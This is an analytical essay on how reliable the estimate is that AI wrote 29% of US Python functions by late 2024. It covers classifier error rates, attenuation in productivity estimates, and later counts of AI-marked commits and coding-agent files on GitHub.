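The June preprint contains two sets of figures for AI use by experience, and they don't agree. In the text, newcomers have a share of 41% and the most experienced developers 28%. In the supplementary table behind this comparison, the corresponding values are 0.466 and 0.364. One possible explanation is that the table contains raw rates and the text contains corrected ones. This is a guess, but if it is right, the two pairs of numbers are enough to work out the TPR and FPR:

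1. Put both groups into the formula for the raw rate. For newcomers, 0.466 = FPR + 0.41 × (TPR − FPR). For veterans, 0.364 = FPR + 0.28 × (TPR − FPR).
2. Subtract the second equation from the first, which leaves 0.102 = 0.13 × (TPR − FPR). The difference between the two rates is therefore about 0.785.
3. Put this back into the equation for veterans. The FPR is 0.364 − 0.28 × 0.785, or about 14%, and the TPR is about 93%.

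Because the shares in the text are rounded to whole percentages, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 12% to 16%, and the true positive rate from 89% to 97%.

Two other results in the preprint fit this explanation. If the classifier's scores follow the equal bell curves used earlier to illustrate its accuracy, rates of 93% and 14% imply an AUC of 0.963, close to the reported 0.9643. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, since the ends of the ranges give 0.94 and 0.99. The other result is in a table on gender, where the average AI shares for women, men and developers of unknown gender are all between 39.9% and 41.4%. These look too high next to a US share of 30.1%, but correcting them with the reconstructed rates lowers them to between 32% and 34%.

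There is also evidence against it. The authors wrote that they used the corrected share throughout the paper, and the chart for 2019 appears consistent with that. Raw rates for that year would be about 14%, which is outside the chart's range, unless it plots differences from a reference group. The text and the table may also describe different periods. The preprint still has the placeholder "202X" for the year of this analysis.

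A third possibility is that they corrected the values in the table but replaced negative ones with zero. The formula gives a negative share for any developer with fewer AI labels than expected by chance, so this would raise the averages. With the illustrative rates, the increase would be about five points at most, so it can't fully explain the gap for veterans, which is more than eight points.

The reconstructed rates are close enough to 90% and 10% that the sensitivity calculations barely change. Each percentage point of error in the false positive rate would still move the 29% share by about 0.9 points. Using the reconstructed rates would affect individual developers more, raising the chance that someone who never uses AI has at least one of eight functions labelled as AI from 57% to 71%.

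### From functions to individual developers

Random errors largely cancel out in national shares, but not in the shares of individual developers, on which the productivity estimate depends. The researchers sort a developer's functions by date, take a moving average over eight of them, and correct it with the same formula. The result is very coarse. With the illustrative rates, the formula gives a share of −12.5% if none of the eight functions gets an AI label, 3.1% if one does, and 112.5% if all eight do. For a developer who uses AI for 29% of functions, the estimate is typically off by about 21 percentage points. The description of the replication files gives developers' shares as fractions from 0 to 1, so the shares in those files are either uncorrected or cut off at 0 and 1.

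Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of functions averaged, so halving it would take a window of 32 functions instead of eight. Many developers don't write that many in a year, and a window that long would mix code from before and after they started using AI. The researchers chose eight as a compromise. Their files also include averages over 4, 16 and 32 functions for comparison.

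Noise of this kind makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is. Suppose that developers commit more code when they use more AI. Random errors will put some heavy users among the light users and the other way round, so the two groups will look more alike than they are. Statisticians call this attenuation. In the simplest case:

measured effect = true effect × (real variation) / (real variation + noise)

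Both kinds of variation are measured as variances, the squares of the typical deviations. If a developer's real AI share typically varied by 21 points from quarter to quarter, the same as the noise, the measured effect would be half the true one. An estimated 3.6% increase in commits would then mean a true increase of 7.2%. This example is hypothetical, and the quarterly figures are less noisy than a single window because they average over several.

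The researchers' method makes the problem worse, although there are good reasons for it. They compare each developer only with the same person in other quarters, so that talent and working habits don't distort the result. This discards the lasting differences between people who use AI a lot and people who hardly use it, which are the easiest to measure, but leaves the noise in the data.

This is why the estimated effects grew when Daniotti and colleagues widened the window to as many as 20 functions, using the same developers each time. They also report that the effects increase substantially when they correct for measurement error.

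They mention measurement error as a promising explanation for why other studies find larger productivity gains. By their calculation, earlier experiments imply a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at an AI share of 29%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* avoids classifier errors by using the AI tools' own records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It estimates that autocomplete increases commits by 40%, and that adding interactive and autonomous agents brings the total increase to 180%. These figures measure the change after a developer adopts a tool, so they are not directly comparable with the effect of a 29% share. The 180% increase also falls to 50% when measured in projects instead of commits, which suggests that commits exaggerate the gain in useful output.

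Attenuation from mislabelling is unlikely to explain such a large difference by itself. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* offers a comparison from its own data, in which AI agents may have written some of the pull requests labelled as human. Agents would have to have written about 37% of those pull requests for a true ratio of 1.25 between the two groups to appear as 1.15.

The productivity estimate also proved less stable than the AI share between the June preprint and the final version. The preprint's main coefficient for commits, 0.073, implies an increase of about 2.2% at an AI share of 30%. The final estimate is 3.6%, more than 50% higher, while the US share moved by only one percentage point.

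### The placebo test

The argument that 3.6% is a lower bound holds only if the errors are random. They might not be, for example if developers write many simple functions in the busy first months of a project, so that false positives and commits rise together. The researchers checked for this using data from before 2022, in what they call a placebo test, and found no statistically significant link between detected AI use and output, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.22. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real link, and researchers usually take values below 0.05 as evidence of one.

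A non-significant result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, so the coefficients are more informative. For commits, the placebo coefficient is −0.108 with a standard error of 0.086, so the 95% range is roughly −0.28 to 0.06. The main June estimate of 0.073 is just above that range. The real range is probably a little wider because there are only about 12 quarters of data, but false positives alone are unlikely to explain the increase in commits.

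The test is weaker for the finding that AI users try out more combinations of libraries. The coefficient for combinations new to the developer is 0.066 before 2022, with a range extending to about 0.15, compared with 0.108 in the full period. False positives could in principle account for all of the full-period effect. The preprint's table and text also don't quite match. The table's coefficient for libraries that no one in the data had used before is −0.002 with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a p-value of about 0.9, far outside the range of p-values given in the text.

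## Which year the 29% describes, and what later counts show

The 29% is the US share for the last months of 2024. Daniotti and colleagues classified functions from the start of 2019 to the end of 2024, and in the results section of the *Science* article they gave the 29% as the share "by the end of 2024". In their June 2025 preprint, they gave a slightly higher estimate of 30.1% for December 2024. In the press release, Neffke referred to the last quarter of that year.

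The published data end in 2024, so the 29% can't refer to late 2025. *Science* received the manuscript on 19 June 2025, and a preprint from that month already contained almost the same estimate. The data weren't extended past 2024, although the researchers had time to add newer code before the journal accepted the final version on 29 December 2025.

The preprint labels its comparison of newcomers and veterans "2024", so it seems to cover a longer period than the 29%. If the US share rose during the year, the 2024 average would be lower than the figure for the last months. The two groups' shares may therefore not be strictly comparable with the 29%.

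### How the date became unclear

The authors wrote "By December 2024" in the preprint's abstract but changed it to "Currently" in the abstract of the *Science* article, although the data still ended in December 2024. *Science* published that abstract on 22 January 2026, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily assume that the 29% describes the end of 2025 or the start of 2026.

The Complexity Science Hub used "early 2025" in the introduction to its press release and next to the list of countries, but the end of 2024 in the rest of the text, and did not explain the difference. The difference may come from a quotation in which Wachs described DeepSeek's breakthroughs as "released after our data ends in early 2025", though this is only a guess. He may have meant that DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, when its well-known R1 model came out, and someone could have misread this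 as the date when the data ended.

News sites dated the figure differently. Inavate's *AI is already writing nearly a third of all new software code* gives both dates, a paragraph apart, in nearly the same words as the press release. On the German technology site heise, Masiero wrote in *AI in software dev* that AI "now" writes almost 30% of Python code in the US software industry, but gave the correct period two sentences later, above a chart that ends in 2024. Masiero also described the 30 million commits as blocks of code, although the classifier labelled only about a sixth as many functions. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* is the clearest account because it gives only the end of 2024.

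The US share rose by about 24 percentage points between 2022 and the end of 2024, or roughly 10 points a year. At that pace, 29% would be too low by two or three points at most if it were used for early 2025. For January 2026, it would be too low by about 10 points, a larger error than if the classifier had caught 75% of AI-generated functions instead of 90%.

### What Microsoft and Google counted

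The *Science* article cites claims about Microsoft and Amazon from spring 2025 to support its estimate. In a public conversation with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on 29 April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories (Crouse, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*).

Nadella's figure was a spoken estimate with a wide range. Taken literally, it covers all the code Microsoft stores, some of it decades old, whereas the 29% covers only new or largely rewritten functions. If a tenth of Microsoft's code dated from after the arrival of AI tools, AI could have written at most 10% of the total, so Nadella probably meant new code. Even then, "written by software" could include output from ordinary code generators, and Microsoft's code is mostly private and in many languages. The range of 20% to 30% also agrees with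 the study's estimates for France, Germany and India.

The *Science* article's comparison with Amazon looks like a mistake, and the preprint probably named the right company, Google. The preprint compares its estimate with figures for Microsoft and Google, and cites a *New York Times* article about Amazon's programmers for the Google figure. The *Science* article cites the same newspaper article but names Amazon instead of Google. Jacobs's summary of the newspaper's report, *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, attributes the figure of more than 30% to Google and gives no comparable share for Amazon. Its main figures for Amazon concern time and money, such as the 4,500 developer-years that Amazon's chief executive said an AI assistant had saved on software upgrades.

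Google's figure covers code that AI suggested and developers accepted. A developer may accept ten lines and delete eight before committing, so Google's figure can be higher than a count of finished code. It may also leave out code that developers pasted from a chatbot, which the Daniotti classifier can detect. The two figures are close, but because they measure different things, both could be right even if they were far apart.

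In October 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported bolder claims from two executives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said in March that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Zuckerberg had predicted in April that AI might do half the development on one project within a year. Both were forecasts, so they can't update the 29% figure.

### Signs of coding agents

Coding agents came into wide use only after the study's data ended. They leave more signs of their use than autocomplete or chatbots do. Claude Code, for example, can name Claude as co-author in the commit message. Many projects also contain an instruction file for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Researchers can count these signs without judging the style of the code.

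The largest of these counts covers 128,018 established GitHub projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (a star is a bookmark from a GitHub user). An estimated 22.20% to 28.66% of them had used a coding agent by 21 February 2026. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Files.** 15,467 projects, or 12.08%, contained files for a coding agent or listed such files among those to keep out of the repository.
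2. **Commits.** Of the other 112,551 projects, 12,951 had at least one commit with a sign of an agent. Adding the two groups gives 28,418 projects, or 22.20%.
3. **Hidden use.** Only 61.03% of the projects in step 1 also had such a commit. If the same is true of agent users without these files, the 12,951 projects in step 2 represent about 21,220. The total is then about 36,690, or 28.66%.

The third step is a rough guess. Someone who keeps agent files out of a project may also switch off the co-author line, in which case even the higher estimate would be too low.

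This range ends so close to 29% by coincidence. A project counts if even one commit shows agent use, and in the typical project that counted, such commits made up only 6.7% of all commits after it started using agents. The method also covers a different kind of AI use. An early run that included 2024 found very few projects using agents that year, while the classifier put AI's share of US functions at almost a third. Most of the code behind the 29% must have come from autocomplete and chatbots, which rarely leave the signs this method looks for.

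### Code that programmers credit to AI

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead identified AI-generated code from comments. The researchers searched GitHub code up to the end of 2025 for 66 phrases such as "by ChatGPT", each combining one of six short words with one of 11 tool names. They then removed comments that mention AI for another reason, for example because the program sends questions to ChatGPT. Written rules handled the clear cases, an LLM judged most of the others, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. This left 19,816 files from 12,749 commits.

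A comment may refer to a whole file or to one function, so the researchers used its position and wording to work out which. They checked 100 of the resulting functions by hand and agreed with the AI label for 87. For comparison, they chose human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first AI credit.

Mao and colleagues also searched for code credited to AI. This method can't measure how much code AI writes, but it can show what that code looks like in real projects. On more than 50 measures, they found much smaller differences between AI and human code than earlier laboratory studies had. They suggest that developers use AI carefully for real work.

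The small differences are another reason to think that the Daniotti classifier, which was trained on unedited LLM output, misses more AI code on GitHub than in its tests. But the method may have mislabeled about one in eight of the "AI" functions, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers 302,600 commits from 6,299 projects that carry signs of any of five AI tools. It includes only projects with known AI commits, so it can't provide an overall share either. It does show that the monthly number of these commits rose sharply from mid-2025, about half a year after the Daniotti data end.

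### Marked commits in widely used software

Two analyses from summer 2026 do give a share of commits. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, published the first, *Who’s Writing Open Source Code?*, on 30 July. It covers about 24,000 commits to 15 projects in the first half of the year. Fewer than 1% had an AI agent as author or named an AI tool as co-author in the commit message. O'Grady called this figure a minimum, since programmers can use AI without marking the commit.

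The 15 projects are not typical of GitHub. O'Grady chose projects that much other software relies on and favoured those written in C, an older language common in operating systems. Two projects supplied 73% of the marked commits, and almost half of the 15 projects had none.

A week later, Andrew Nesbitt, in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), repeated the count on 5,682 repositories. These hold the packages that other software depends on most, across 16 registries (catalogues from which programmers download packages). He also searched for two further kinds of marker, such as a line that credits a tool with assistance. His share for the first half of 2026 was 4.13%. To find out why it was so much higher, he ran his program on RedMonk's 15 projects as well:

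| Projects | RedMonk's two markers | All four markers |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Nesbitt's 5,682 | 3.57% | 4.13% |

The extra markers added about half a percentage point in each row, while the change of projects added about three points. Any percentage for "open source" therefore depends heavily on which projects the researcher picks. Even in the larger set, ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits, and most active repositories had none.

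The marked share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, with the largest jump in February and March. Nearly all of that jump came from Claude Code, whose co-author lines appeared in 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March. Anthropic released two new models in February, which may have attracted users. Commits marked by Cursor, a rival tool, rose from 1 to 48 over the same months, so programmers had probably not become more open about using AI in general.

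Commits with an agent as the author made up about 0.4% at both the start and end of the year. Almost all the growth came from commits in which a person named an AI tool as a helper.

For packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python, Nesbitt found markers on 2.57% of commits over the whole year. This figure is the closest match to the Daniotti study by language, but it covers developers from all countries and only heavily used packages.

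### Projects, commits and functions

None of this means that AI use has fallen from 29% to 5%. The percentages have different units:

| Unit | Code covered | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that look AI-generated | Public Python projects, US developers | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Projects with any sign of a coding agent | 128,018 established projects | Up to February 2026 | 22% to 29% |
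| Commits with an AI marker | RedMonk's 15 projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| Commits with an AI marker | Nesbitt's 5,682 repositories | July 2026 | 5.3% |

An invented example shows how far such shares can differ. Suppose ten projects have 100 commits each. An agent made 20 of the commits in one project, and each added three new functions, for a total of 60. People made the other 980 commits and added 20 functions per 100 commits, for a total of 196. AI was then used in 10% of the projects, made 2% of the commits and wrote 23% of the new functions.

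People's commits add few functions in this example because many real commits only fix a line or update a document. Agents also tend to make larger commits. In established projects that use agents, the median AI-assisted commit adds 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. In Nesbitt's data, about 19% of the active repositories had at least one marked commit during the year, but only 2.9% of all commits had a marker.

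Markers also miss a lot of AI use. Nesbitt found instruction files for agents in 353 repositories, and 125 of these (35%) had no marked commit during the year. In the larger count, 39% of projects with agent files had no visible agent commit. Neither number includes people who use AI without leaving any sign.

The August 2025 figure suggests that a very large part of AI code was unmarked at that time. Fewer than one in 200 commits to the most important packages had a marker, eight months after the classifier had estimated that AI wrote 29% of US functions. Maintainers of important packages may be more cautious with AI than other programmers, and one figure counts commits while the other counts functions. But even if the true share were half the classifier's estimate, the gap would be hard to explain without a great deal of unmarked AI code.

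The marked share is a "floor," as O'Grady calls it, only for the share of commits in which AI had some part, and only if the markers are genuine. The share of code that AI wrote could be lower, because a person may have written most of a marked commit.

### How much has changed since 2024

In Nesbitt's data, the marked share grew elevenfold in 11 months. AI's share of functions can't have grown that much from 29%, because it would be far above 100%. RedMonk offers two explanations for growth of this kind: more tools now add a marker automatically, and programmers have adopted a new type of tool that does more of the work. O'Grady thinks both are true but could not separate their effects with his data.

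Total activity on GitHub has also grown. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, who wrote in early April that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week. The 2025 total averages about 19 million a week. If people still made that many by themselves and AI tools made all the rest, AI's share of commits would be 93%. This is an extreme case, since Daigle did not say who or what made the extra commits, and ordinary scripts can commit code too. But it is hard to think of anything other than AI that could have caused most of the increase.

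The packages in Nesbitt's study had no such surge. They received about 308,000 commits in the first half of 2026, roughly 10% more than the approximately 281,000 in the other six months of his study year. Most of GitHub's growth must therefore have happened elsewhere, perhaps in new, small or private projects. The count of 128,018 projects is consistent with this for new projects, since about 26% of the youngest had files for coding agents, compared with 8% of the oldest.

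AI's share of the code covered by the Daniotti study has probably risen faster than its share of the code in the most important packages, because the study includes small personal projects. The US share in 2026 is therefore almost certainly above 29%, but counts of markers can't show by how much.

The study describes its method as a way to monitor AI use in real time, but an exact update would require retraining the classifier on code from newer models and from agents, then running it on functions from 2025 and 2026.
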